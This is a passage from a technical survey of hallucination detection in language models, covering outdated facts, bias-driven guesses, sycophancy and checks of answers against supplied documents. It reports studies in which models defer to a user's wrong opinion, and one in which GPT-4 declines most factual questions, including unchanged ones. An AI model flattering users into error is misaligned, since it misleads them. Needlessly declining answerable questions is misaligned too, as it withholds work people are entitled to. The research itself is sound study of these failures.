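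Such a score can still do well in a test that mixes different kinds of facts. For example, the test might also include 100 birthplaces, which have a risk of 0 and which the model answers correctly. Each stale answer would then score higher than these 100 correct answers and tie with the other 74. With ties counted as half, the AUROC would be (100 + 37) / 174, or about 0.79, even though the detector gives every office the same score.

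Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, built a detector on this principle. They trained a small language model to predict how long a fact will stay true, using durations from Wikidata and news articles. Its output is a probability for each of 13 lengths of time. If *m* is the time between the model's training and the question, and *d* is the duration of the fact, they adjust the answering model's confidence *c* to

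*c*ₘ = *c* × P(*d* ≥ *m*)

A fact with a 40% chance of lasting three years would keep 40% of its original confidence after a three-year gap.

The test used 322 questions, 157 of which had answers that changed between 2018 and 2021. Two systems were trained on the 2018 answers and graded against the correct answers for 2021. One system, T5, answered from memory, and the other, DPR, retrieved passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between a system's confidence and the share of its answers that were right, so lower is better.

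| Confidence score | T5 calibration error | T5 AUROC | DPR calibration error | DPR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| Lowered equally for all answers | 0.180 | 0.757 | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| Lowered by predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| Set to 0 if the answer had changed | 0.116 | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.708 |

Predicting durations roughly halved the calibration error but hardly changed the AUROC. The adjusted confidence was a better estimate of how often the systems were right, but it was not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For DPR, most of the improvement in calibration came from lowering every score. The AUROC is not a very sensitive measure here, since even perfect information about which answers had changed (last row) raised it only for DPR. Both systems were wrong on more than 60% of questions even when graded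 against the 2018 answers, so many of their errors had nothing to do with staleness.

A general-purpose model can avoid most outdated answers by declining most questions, whether or not their answers have changed. When Zhang and Choi put the same questions to GPT-4, it declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not.

Duration estimates are more useful for deciding when to look something up. In another experiment, Zhang and Choi kept T5's answer if the predicted chance that the fact had changed was below 50%. Otherwise, they used DPR with a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. This combination got 20.5% of the questions right and used retrieval for 46% of them. T5 alone got 17.4% right, and retrieving every time got 19.6%.

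A more recent result seems to challenge the unchanged-score argument. Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff, and its AUROC on unseen facts was 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model. Token entropy, semantic entropy and probes designed to detect uncertainty or falsehood averaged only 0.49 to 0.57. These AUROCs measure how well each method separated changed facts from unchanged ones, regardless of whether the model's answer was right.

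The argument does not apply to the probe because the second premise is false in this case. The probe's training labels came from a copy of Wikidata dated April 2026, well after the models' cutoffs, so training gave it information about later events. Once trained, the probe is as fixed as the model, so if another office changes hands tomorrow, the probe's score for that office will stay the same. Part of its success may also come from the kind of risk estimate described above, since coaches change more often than owners.

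Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe responds to more than the type of question. They gave two models identical prompts about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score from its own probe with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998. This is good evidence that the two probes had learned different things about the same facts. But the experiment compares two models, each with its own probe, while the world stays the same, so it does not contradict the argument. Some comparisons also used up to 985 prompts, more than the fifth of the dataset held back for testing, so they probably included facts the probes were trained on.

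### When the evidence is out of date

To tell that an answer is out of date, a detector needs the date the question refers to, evidence that covers that date, and a rule for choosing between sources of different dates.

The date a question refers to is often implicit. "Who runs Norvane?" is about today, while Lindqvist may be the correct answer to "Who ran Norvane in 2024?" *LLMLagBench* warns that even models with access to a search engine may not recognise that a question depends on the date.

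Evidence has a date as well. Naming someone as the holder of an office is correct for a date *t* if

start of tenure ≤ *t* < end of tenure

A page that was accurate on an earlier date *d* shows that the person held the office on *d*, but not whether they left it between *d* and *t*. An entailment check that ignores dates will miss this distinction. If a two-year-old page describes Lindqvist as chief executive and Lindqvist has since left, the check will still find that the page supports the model's sentence, and the detector will accept a false statement.

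Early benchmarks could not measure this problem well. FreshQA tested whether models gave current answers to 600 hand-curated questions, but it did not record the outdated answers. Later benchmarks such as PAT-Questions updated their answers automatically. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *HoH*, a benchmark that includes the outdated answers and the text that once supported them. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and used language models to write questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and a search engine that holds both current and old versions of the articles.

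Ordinary search returned at least one outdated document in the top five results for 88% of questions, and at least one document with the current answer for 87%. Giving less weight to older documents cut the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current answer to 70%.

Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether models could resolve the conflict themselves. They gave each model today's date, the date of every passage, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% incorrectly, and expressed uncertainty on the rest. With one outdated passage added, it answered 81% correctly and 15% incorrectly.

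The order of the passages made a large difference to accuracy, and the better order depended on the model. Llama-3.1-70B got 88% right with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the oldest first, getting 62% right, compared with 41% with the newest first.

The passages in *HoH* contain conflicting answers, so a model has a chance to notice the disagreement. Ahmed and colleagues studied what happens when the only document is outdated and the model already has the right answer. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and counted how often one outdated document turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Without any instruction to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. An instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge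 raised the rates to 66% and 75%. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 correct medical answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

An evidence check has a similar set-up, because it is meant to judge a claim by the document. The experiments tested models answering questions rather than checking claims, so the same rates may not apply to a checker. But they suggest that a checker will not reliably use its own knowledge when that knowledge is more recent than its documents.

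Adding a date to the document is not enough. In a separate experiment on 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The document's advice still applied on one date but not the other, yet the models' answers changed only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the newer answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave this information and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

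A detector can easily find a document's publication date, but the large models needed the date when the document stopped being valid. Laws, software manuals and official registers often record that date. Ordinary web pages rarely do, and a page modified yesterday can still contain an out-of-date biography.

Always choosing the newest source also has drawbacks. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers, programs that sort retrieved passages to put the most useful first. For each of 7,316 questions about a current fact, the re-ranker had to find the one passage with the current answer among 51 dated passages. Always putting that passage first would score 100, and always putting it second would score 50. On questions that asked explicitly for the latest fact, Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored highest, with 66.

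TempRALM, a method with a built-in preference for recent text, scored 78 on questions about changing facts, against 62 for Qwen3-Reranker-8B. On questions where recency didn't matter, it scored only 40, against 61. An and colleagues searched for better instructions for the re-ranker. With one of these, the re-ranker scored 78 on changing facts and 61 on the other questions.

Ranking documents by date as well as relevance only partly protects a model from outdated information. When Ahmed and colleagues ranked one current and two outdated documents this way, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could favour the outdated documents.

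### The former chief executive

In the Norvane briefing, the user asks for the company's current chief executive, but the attached accounts cover last year, when Lindqvist was still in charge. If the accounts accurately name her as chief executive for that year, a detector that ignores dates will treat them as support for an answer that names her as the current one.

The accounts can mislead even a detector that considers dates. If the training data is 18 months old and the office changes hands every five years on average, the estimated risk that the answer is out of date is 26%. The accounts confirm that Lindqvist was in office at the end of last year. If that was nine months ago, the estimated risk falls to 1 − exp(−0.15), or about 14%. A detector with a 20% threshold would flag the sentence before reading the accounts and clear it afterwards. The calculation is sound, but the detector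 would be clearing a false sentence, because Lindqvist has since left.

The company register can show that the answer is out of date if it records her departure last spring and the appointment of her successor. The detector should prefer the register because its entry covers today's date, regardless of which document was published or modified last. If the register has not yet recorded the change, the detector can establish only that her name was right at the end of last year. It should then report that date with its verdict instead of marking the sentence as supported.

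The Lindqvist error is not a hallucination under HalluLens's definition, so a benchmark that used that definition would count the detector's warning as a false alarm, even though the register proves the sentence wrong.

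## Why do errors caused by bias look like knowledge?

A newer document can correct the sentence about Anna Lindqvist because that sentence was once true. But Paul Moreau is Canadian, and the sentence calling him French was never true. The model guessed his nationality from his surname.

Bias here means relying on spurious correlations in the training data. Some are social stereotypes, as when a model assumes that an unnamed surgeon is a man. Others are ordinary regularities, such as the link between surnames and nationalities.

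If the model never learned Norvane's founding year, its answers vary between attempts, and a detector can measure that. The model doesn't know Moreau's nationality either, but his surname biases it strongly towards one answer, so it would probably write "French" every time.

A model can also learn a false statement directly, because people have written it many times. If thousands of web pages claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model can learn the claim the same way it learns facts. TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark, tests for such misconceptions, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that models reproduce common human falsehoods. Spurious correlations can cause errors even when the training text is true. Even if every page about a French person named Moreau is accurate, a model trained on those pages can still get a Canadian Moreau's nationality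 wrong.

### Guessing from a surname

Suppose there are 100 cities and each surname has a link to one of them. With probability *ρ* = 0.9, a person's birthplace is the linked city. Otherwise it is a random choice from all 100, which can also land on the linked one. If a model has never encountered a person and guesses the linked city, it is right with probability

0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.901

Out of 1,000 such guesses, about 901 will be right and 99 wrong, with the errors all concerning people who do not fit the pattern for their surname. A confidence of about 0.9 is therefore well calibrated. But all 1,000 answers have the same confidence, so a detector that relies on it has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. As with the offices that change hands every few years, the model has a good estimate of the risk but no evidence about which answers are wrong.

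Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested detectors on guesses like these. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to these attributes with a strength *ρ* between 0 and 1. They then trained small language models on 50 short texts about each of the first 10,000 people, followed by questions and answers about 5,000 of them. The texts contained no errors, so the models could not have copied their mistakes from them.

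For the detection test, they asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of new people, whom they created by changing those people's middle names. They compared five detectors:

- Perplexity.
- Logit entropy, another name for token entropy.
- Window entropy, which measures the same thing within a short stretch of text.
- A score based on attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to the one the model is about to write.
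- A probe on the hidden states.

Some of these worked well when *ρ* was 0, but their AUROCs fell as *ρ* rose, and most were no longer reliable at 0.9. The same thing happened with SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model that Wang and colleagues trained further on the profiles. The new people in that test were not altered copies of known ones, so the drop there can't be due to a changed middle name being easy to miss.

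The 100-city example suggests why. At *ρ* = 0, the model has no basis for choosing a city for a new person, so its answer has a probability of about 1% and a negative log-probability of 4.6. At *ρ* = 0.9, the probability is 90% and the negative log-probability is 0.1. For a person the model has memorised well, the negative log-probability is close to 0 in both cases. The gap between new and memorised people is therefore easy to detect at *ρ* = 0, but at *ρ* = 0.9 it is so small that it can disappear if the model has memorised some people slightly better than others.

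The wording of a question can cause the same problem as names. Wang and colleagues linked the wording of a question to the profession it asked about. Perplexity had an AUROC of almost 1 without the link, but the AUROC fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

The surname test labels people by whether the model has seen them, not by whether its answer is right, because a person created by changing a middle name has no true birthplace. Suppose a detector gives one score to 1,000 known people, all of whom the model gets right, and a higher score to the 1,000 new people in the example, of whom the model gets 901 right and 99 wrong. The detector's AUROC is 1 if the labels are known and new, but (1,000 + 901/2) / 1,901, or about 0.76, if they are right and wrong. So even a detector that perfectly distinguished guesses from memories would raise 901 false alarms to catch 99 errors.

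Training the model to decline runs into the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues added training examples in which the right reply to a question about an unknown person was "I don't know". As *ρ* rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people. They hardly ever gave a wrong answer about a known person, and most of the lost accuracy came from declining questions they should have been able to answer. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

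### Why generalisation hides the guess

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that confidence must fail in such cases. They use kernel regression, which predicts a point's label from the labels of nearby training points. The points lie on a sphere, and each is labeled +1 or −1. In some regions, 99% of the labels are the same, much as a surname might predict a fact about most people who have it. Elsewhere, the labels are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely, so a model can only learn them one by one. The predictor's output lies roughly between −1 and +1, and its distance from 0 serves as the confidence.

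If the predictor counts only extremely close points as near, it memorises every training point and outputs 0 everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, since an output of 0 means the point is new. But the predictor has learned nothing it can apply to new points.

If the predictor smooths over neighbouring points, it learns the pattern. Its predictions are confident throughout the regions with consistent labels, including at points outside its training data. In the coin-flip region it averages the labels to about 0, so its confidence is low even at points it was trained on.

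The case most like a language model is a predictor that fits every training point exactly and still predicts well on new ones. Wang and colleagues prove that, as the training set grows, this predictor's confidence at new points in the consistent regions approaches at least 0.98, which is the 99% of majority labels minus the 1% of exceptions. A detector with a fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept all of these guesses once the training set is large enough. The predictor has to learn the pattern to generalise, and learning it also makes the predictor confident about points it has never seen.

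The proof covers detectors that compare confidence with a fixed threshold, not those that use probes or outside evidence. Its connection to language models depends on an idealisation of very wide neural networks. The guesses it describes are right 99% of the time. The proof explains why these detectors cannot tell such guesses from memories, but the number of errors depends on how often strong associations mislead real models.

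### Strong associations in real questions

Nobody can set *ρ* for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly a question and an answer are associated. For the entities in each, they calculated

articles that mention both / articles that mention either

They asked each model questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, repeating each question ten times and taking the most common answer. They then sorted the questions into five groups by the strength of the association.

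When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one. Adve's name has almost no overlap with either (0.0006 and 0.0002).

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, Wang and colleagues could measure only the model's stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the agreement among its ten answers. Both rose with the strength of the association. They ran the wider set of detectors on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The detectors' AUROCs fell steadily as the association grew stronger, and in the group with the strongest associations, most detectors were barely better than chance.

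Co-occurrence is an imperfect measure of bias, because a person and their real birthplace also tend to appear in the same articles. A high overlap can therefore mean that the model was trained on a lot of text about the right answer, and the rise in confidence could partly reflect that knowledge. The fall in AUROC is stronger evidence because it measures how well right and wrong answers can be told apart within each group, although the groups may differ in other ways. The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 are consistent with the synthetic experiments, but they do not show how well a probe would work on those models.

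### Errors that depend on the person's name

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for associations inside the model instead. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

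If a wrong answer's probabilities changed by more than the average for correct answers, Cheang and colleagues called it an associated hallucination, because it depended strongly on the name. They called the other errors unassociated. One of their examples is the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that appears alongside his name in many texts. For an obscure person, by contrast, the model may write a plausible city that has little to do with the name.

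| Category | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated, but the share depended on how well known the person was. Among the least-viewed people on Wikipedia, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most-viewed, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so nearly 30% of the errors were associated. Users probably ask about well-known people more often, so associated errors are probably more common in ordinary use than in the full set.

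Cheang and colleagues then tested how well detectors could separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Detector | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
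| Probe on the hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The last-token probe was the best on both kinds of error, but its score of 0.69 is too low for most uses. At a threshold of 0.5, detection caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers.

The hidden states of the last token show the same contrast. At layer 25, those of unassociated errors had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to one another, while those of correct answers and of associated errors varied much more, with a similarity of about 0.2 within each group. When the model makes little use of the name, much of the hidden state reflects the wording of the prompt, which is the same for every name. A probe can learn to recognise that pattern, but associated errors have no such common pattern for it to learn.

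Refusal training gave similar results. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, LLaMA declined to answer in 82% of new cases of that kind. It declined in only 28% of cases that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% for cases it had previously answered correctly. Even after training on associated errors, it declined in only 33% of new associated cases.

The labelling method limits what these results can show. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for a strong dependence on the name, which is also typical of correct answers. They then tested detectors that partly respond to that dependence, so some overlap between these errors and correct answers was inevitable. Semantic entropy was likewise bound to do badly on errors selected because the model repeats them. They also disturbed the hidden states of the name and of the last token, and associated errors again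 reacted like correct answers. This supports their account, but the last token gets its information about the person through the same attention that they used for the labels, so the last-token test is not fully independent of the labelling.

The blocking test also doesn't show why an answer depends on the name. Blocking attention to "Paul Moreau" hides his surname as well as anything the model has learned about him. If the model guesses that his father was also called Moreau, the answer depends heavily on the name and could count as associated, even if the model has learned nothing about his family. An outdated answer, such as the name of a former spouse, could also count as associated. A model might also be biased towards giving the same common birth year to everyone it doesn't know, but that error would count as unassociated because the answer hardly depends on the name.

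The associated group is therefore a mixture, so its AUROCs do not measure the effect of spurious correlations alone. Still, LLaMA makes many errors that depend on the person's name at least as strongly as a typical correct answer does, and all six detectors do much worse on them. The tests used two fairly small models and four kinds of short answer, so the 16% is unlikely to hold for other models and tasks.

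### Evidence about the individual case

A model can make an error caused by bias even when it encodes the right answer. *HACK* (2025) induced such errors by adding personas or typos to prompts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in much stronger models without altering the prompts.

One test set contains 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and ask which of two candidates fits the description. Most of the description fits both, but one fact rules out one of them. In a simplified example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description is of a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. The answer must be Fermi, but the mention of relativity may lead a model to choose Einstein.

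When the models were given only the two scientists' names and the description, their error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage. When Hu and colleagues supplied profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate was 3.4%.

The researchers also asked the models separately about the two facts needed to choose between the candidates. With its low thinking setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both facts right on 76% of questions, yet it chose the wrong scientist on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, such cases made up 53% of errors. The models therefore made many of their errors on questions where they could recall the relevant facts when asked directly.

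Hu and colleagues suspect that these errors come from specific associations, such as those between a scientist and a particular award or institution. A general preference for famous people does not explain them, because all the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one.

Several methods were tested on whether they could detect these errors in answers generated by Llama-3.1-8B. Those that used no outside evidence had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.66, with semantic entropy the lowest. MiniCheck, a checking program that received the scientists' profiles after the model had answered, reached 0.81 when it checked one candidate and 0.99 when it compared both.

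The 0.99 is close to a best case because the detector had complete profiles of the only two possible answers, and the questions came from those same profiles. A detector in ordinary use would have to find the documents itself and might not have a second candidate to compare. The accounts and the company register don't help with the Moreau sentence. A biography that calls him Canadian would settle the matter, because it is evidence about him and not about people with similar names.

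### Removing the cue and asking again

When no such document is available, a detector can change the part of the question that may have misled the model. Tong and colleagues study this approach. In their example, the question asks which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. One possible reason is that its training data links Clapton more strongly with Warner Bros.

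They describe the choice as a competition between two associations, *r* for the right answer and *w* for the wrong one. Under some simplifying assumptions, the odds of the right answer to question *x* are proportional to

(*π*ᵣ / *π*_w) × (P(*x* | *r*) / P(*x* | *w*))

Here *π* is how common each association is in the training data, and P(*x* | *r*) is how likely the question's wording is given association *r*. If the question fits the right answer three times as well, but the wrong association is six times as common, the product is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, which favors the wrong answer.

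Tong and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by further training three models on texts about 50 pairs of fictional people. The people in each pair shared several facts, but the texts mentioned one of those facts more often for one person than for the other. The greater the imbalance, the more a mention of that fact shifted the models towards the person more often linked to it. The effect was large for Ministral-3 and small for Llama-3.2. Because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, this experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the Wikipedia overlaps.

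Strong reliance on one word is not by itself a sign of error, because a correct answer can also depend on a single informative word. When Tong and colleagues blanked out a keyword such as an award or a university, the model's preference between the two candidates moved by an average of 0.45 in log-probability per token for wrong answers and 0.50 for correct ones.

Their detector finds the keyword that most influenced the choice, removes it, and has the model answer again. The model often switches to the other candidate if the keyword was misleading, and tends to become undecided if it was good evidence. On questions from the scientist benchmark where the model knew the relevant facts, the method had an AUROC of 0.91. On the same kind of question, Hu and colleagues got 0.52 from semantic entropy, 0.73 from their best probe and 0.93 from comparing profiles. The two papers may not have used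 the same model, so the comparison between them is rough, but it suggests that removing a keyword can give much of the benefit that the documents provide.

When a model has the relevant knowledge and a question offers only two answers, moving it away from the wrong answer moves it towards the right one. This is harder with open questions. Suppose a model says that Moreau, the founder of Norvane Instruments, is French. A detector could test this by asking for the nationality of "the founder of Norvane Instruments" without giving his name. If the model had learned that he is Canadian but the surname had overridden that knowledge, the new question might bring out the right answer. If the training data never mentioned his nationality, the model may decline to answer or name another country, which shows that "French" was a guess but not that it was wrong.

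All 1,000 new people in the surname example are in this second position. Without the surname, the model would have no information favoring one city over another, so its answers would change for nearly everyone, including the 901 people it had placed correctly. Identifying the 99 errors requires outside evidence about the individuals.

A detector could look for other errors by removing information from the question instead of adding a missing document. Hu and colleagues describe a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, apparently because the short distance outweighs the need to bring the car. A detector could leave out the distance and check whether the advice changes. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

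### When the user supplies the cue

Sometimes the misleading cue is the user's own opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. Researchers usually attribute it to training on human feedback, which can reward agreement and comes after the training that links surnames with nationalities. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tests for sycophancy by putting a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. The suggested answer is always wrong.

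A model may also give way because it was unsure to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, separated the two explanations by measuring uncertainty before applying any pressure. They put each question to a model 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and recorded whether its answers agreed. Next, the model answered a version with four options, after which the prompt suggested a fifth, incorrect option and let the model keep its answer or switch. The table gives the share of questions on which models switched:

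| Subject | GPT-5.4, samples all agreed | GPT-5.4, samples differed | Seven-model average, all agreed | Seven-model average, differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models were more likely to switch answers when they were uncertain, but they sometimes switched even when all 50 or 100 samples agreed. Guo and colleagues counted every switch, including those away from wrong answers, and did not measure detection. Still, the results suggest a weakness in any detector that resamples an answer with the user's opinion still in the conversation. The opinion could push every sample in the same direction, and the detector would count their agreement as evidence that the answer is reliable.

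The detector could instead remove the user's opinion and ask again. A changed answer would show that the opinion had influenced the model, but the user may have been right. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) allows for this by testing both correct and incorrect opinions. *BASIL* (2025) notes that a user's belief can be legitimate evidence, so it also attributes the same belief to a third party. If the model moves further toward the belief when it is the user's, the difference suggests deference to the user.

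Suppose a user writes, "Moreau is French, isn't he?" and the model agrees. The detector queries the model about his nationality twice more, once without the remark and once with the remark attributed to a colleague. If the model answers "Canadian" both times, it was probably deferring to the user. If it answers "French" both times, it didn't need the user's opinion to produce that answer, and the surname could still be the cause.

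## How can a detector tell that a model ignored the text it was given?

A detector needs outside evidence to check Paul Moreau's nationality, but the accounts alone are enough to check Norvane's revenue. The accounts put revenue at $4.2m, but the model wrote $5.0m. The detector still has to find the right line and read it correctly.

### Four causes of one wrong figure

Four different failures could have produced the "$5.0m":

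- **Missing answer:** the user attached only part of the accounts, without the revenue figure, and the model filled the gap.
- **Overlooked answer:** the figure was deep in a long document and had no influence on what the model wrote.
- **Overridden answer:** the model processed the $4.2m, but an old forecast of $5.0m from its training data prevailed.
- **Misread answer:** the accounts list a budget of $5.0m next to the actual $4.2m, and the model copied the wrong column.

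Context neglect occurs when the text contains the answer but the model overlooks or overrides it and writes something remembered or invented instead. If the text has no revenue figure, making one up is not context neglect. Neither is copying a figure from the wrong column, because the model used the text, though incorrectly. Any detector that measures how much the model relied on the text has trouble catching this last error, since the model relied on it heavily.

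### Does the text contain an answer?

A detector can check whether a text contains enough information to answer a question without looking at what the model wrote. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient for a question if there is a plausible answer given the information in the text. Reaching that answer can involve combining facts from the text, but not adding missing ones. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille. A text with an incorrect answer can also be sufficient, because the definition only requires the answer to be plausible.

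An entailment check, by contrast, tests whether the text supports a particular answer. The Norvane accounts contain enough information to answer the question about revenue, but they do not entail "$5.0m". This suggests that the model ignored or misread them. If the accounts were insufficient, the same answer would suggest that the model lacked the information it needed.

Joren and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer a question. When its prompt included one worked example, the model's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then applied it to three question-answering datasets, and it classified the text as insufficient for 55% of the questions in one of them, Musique.

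Models declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. But a detector that flagged every answer based on insufficient text would raise many false alarms, because the stronger models answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer or a missing fact in training, and sometimes they guessed correctly between a few options. The detector would also miss the errors these models made when the text was sufficient, some of which came from failing to combine facts or do the arithmetic.

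### Checking one claim at a time

Suppose the model writes, "Revenue was $5.0m last year, up 25%." An entailment check has three steps:

1. It splits the sentence into claims that make sense on their own: "Norvane's revenue last year was $5.0m" and "Norvane's revenue grew by 25% last year."
2. It divides the accounts into passages and looks for the ones most relevant to each claim. For the first claim, it finds "Turnover for the year was $4,187 thousand."
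3. It estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. If these are 2%, 90% and 8%, the suspicion score could be 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

Each step can fail. The search may miss the passage because the accounts use "turnover" where the model wrote "revenue". If the model had correctly written "$4.2m", the checker would wrongly flag the sentence unless it recognised the paraphrase and worked out that $4,187 thousand rounds to $4.2m.

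Checking that an answer's numbers appear in the passage is not enough either. In an example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of answers with their unsupported parts marked, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. A model told the user to book between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Both numbers are in the passage, but they belong to the general recommendation.

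A checker that looks for the one best passage to support each claim can wrongly flag claims that depend on several passages. If a report gives two years' revenues on different pages, no single passage supports the correct claim that revenue grew by 5%, so the checker would flag it. Giving the checker the whole document avoids this problem, but a long document may exceed the checker's input limit or make the relevant lines harder to find.

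### Results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a common test for these methods. Niu and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, the same 2,965 inputs and collected 17,790 responses. The tasks were answering questions from web passages, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. Two people independently marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third review settled large differences. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of the marked passages, so even people often disagree about where an error begins and ends.

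About 43% of responses contained a hallucination. The rate was 69% for the business descriptions and about 30% for the other tasks. Additions that the text did not support were much more common than contradictions like the $5.0m figure.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, compared several checkers on 600 of these responses, half of them with hallucinations. No source document appeared in both the development and test sets. The RAGTruth test set had 1,591 sentences, of which 213 were at least partly unsupported. Bouke also used TofuEval, which has summaries of meetings, and RAGBench, which has short answers to questions. These are the AUROCs for individual sentences:

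| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

AlignScore and MiniCheck are smaller models trained to check facts. The judge, a general model with 14 billion parameters, received a prompt for every sentence.

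The trained checkers did better when they read the whole text. MiniCheck's AUROC on RAGTruth rose from 0.792 when it read one passage at a time to 0.831 when it read everything. But nearly all the RAGTruth texts fit within Bouke's limit of 1,800 tokens, roughly three pages, so the results are weak evidence of how the checkers would do on something as long as a full set of company accounts. On RAGBench, the limit cut off part of the text in about a quarter of cases, which may be one reason every checker did worse there.

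### Taking the text away

Another approach is to measure how much the text affects the probability of the answer. A model, called the scorer, processes the same answer twice, once with the supplied text and once without it. For each token, the detector subtracts the log-probability without the text from the log-probability with it, and then averages over the sentence:

gap = average of [ln *p*(token with text) − ln *p*(token without text)]

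A small gap is suspicious because it means the text did little to make the sentence more likely. These invented probabilities for the revenue figure show what the gap can and cannot detect:

| Figure and its source | With accounts | Without accounts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.2m, copied correctly | 90% | 5% | 2.89 |
| $5.0m, from memory | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| $5.0m, copied from the budget column | 60% | 5% | 2.48 |

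The gap reveals a figure the model remembered, but not one it misread from the text. Bouke therefore treats the gap as a measure of how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the text supports it.

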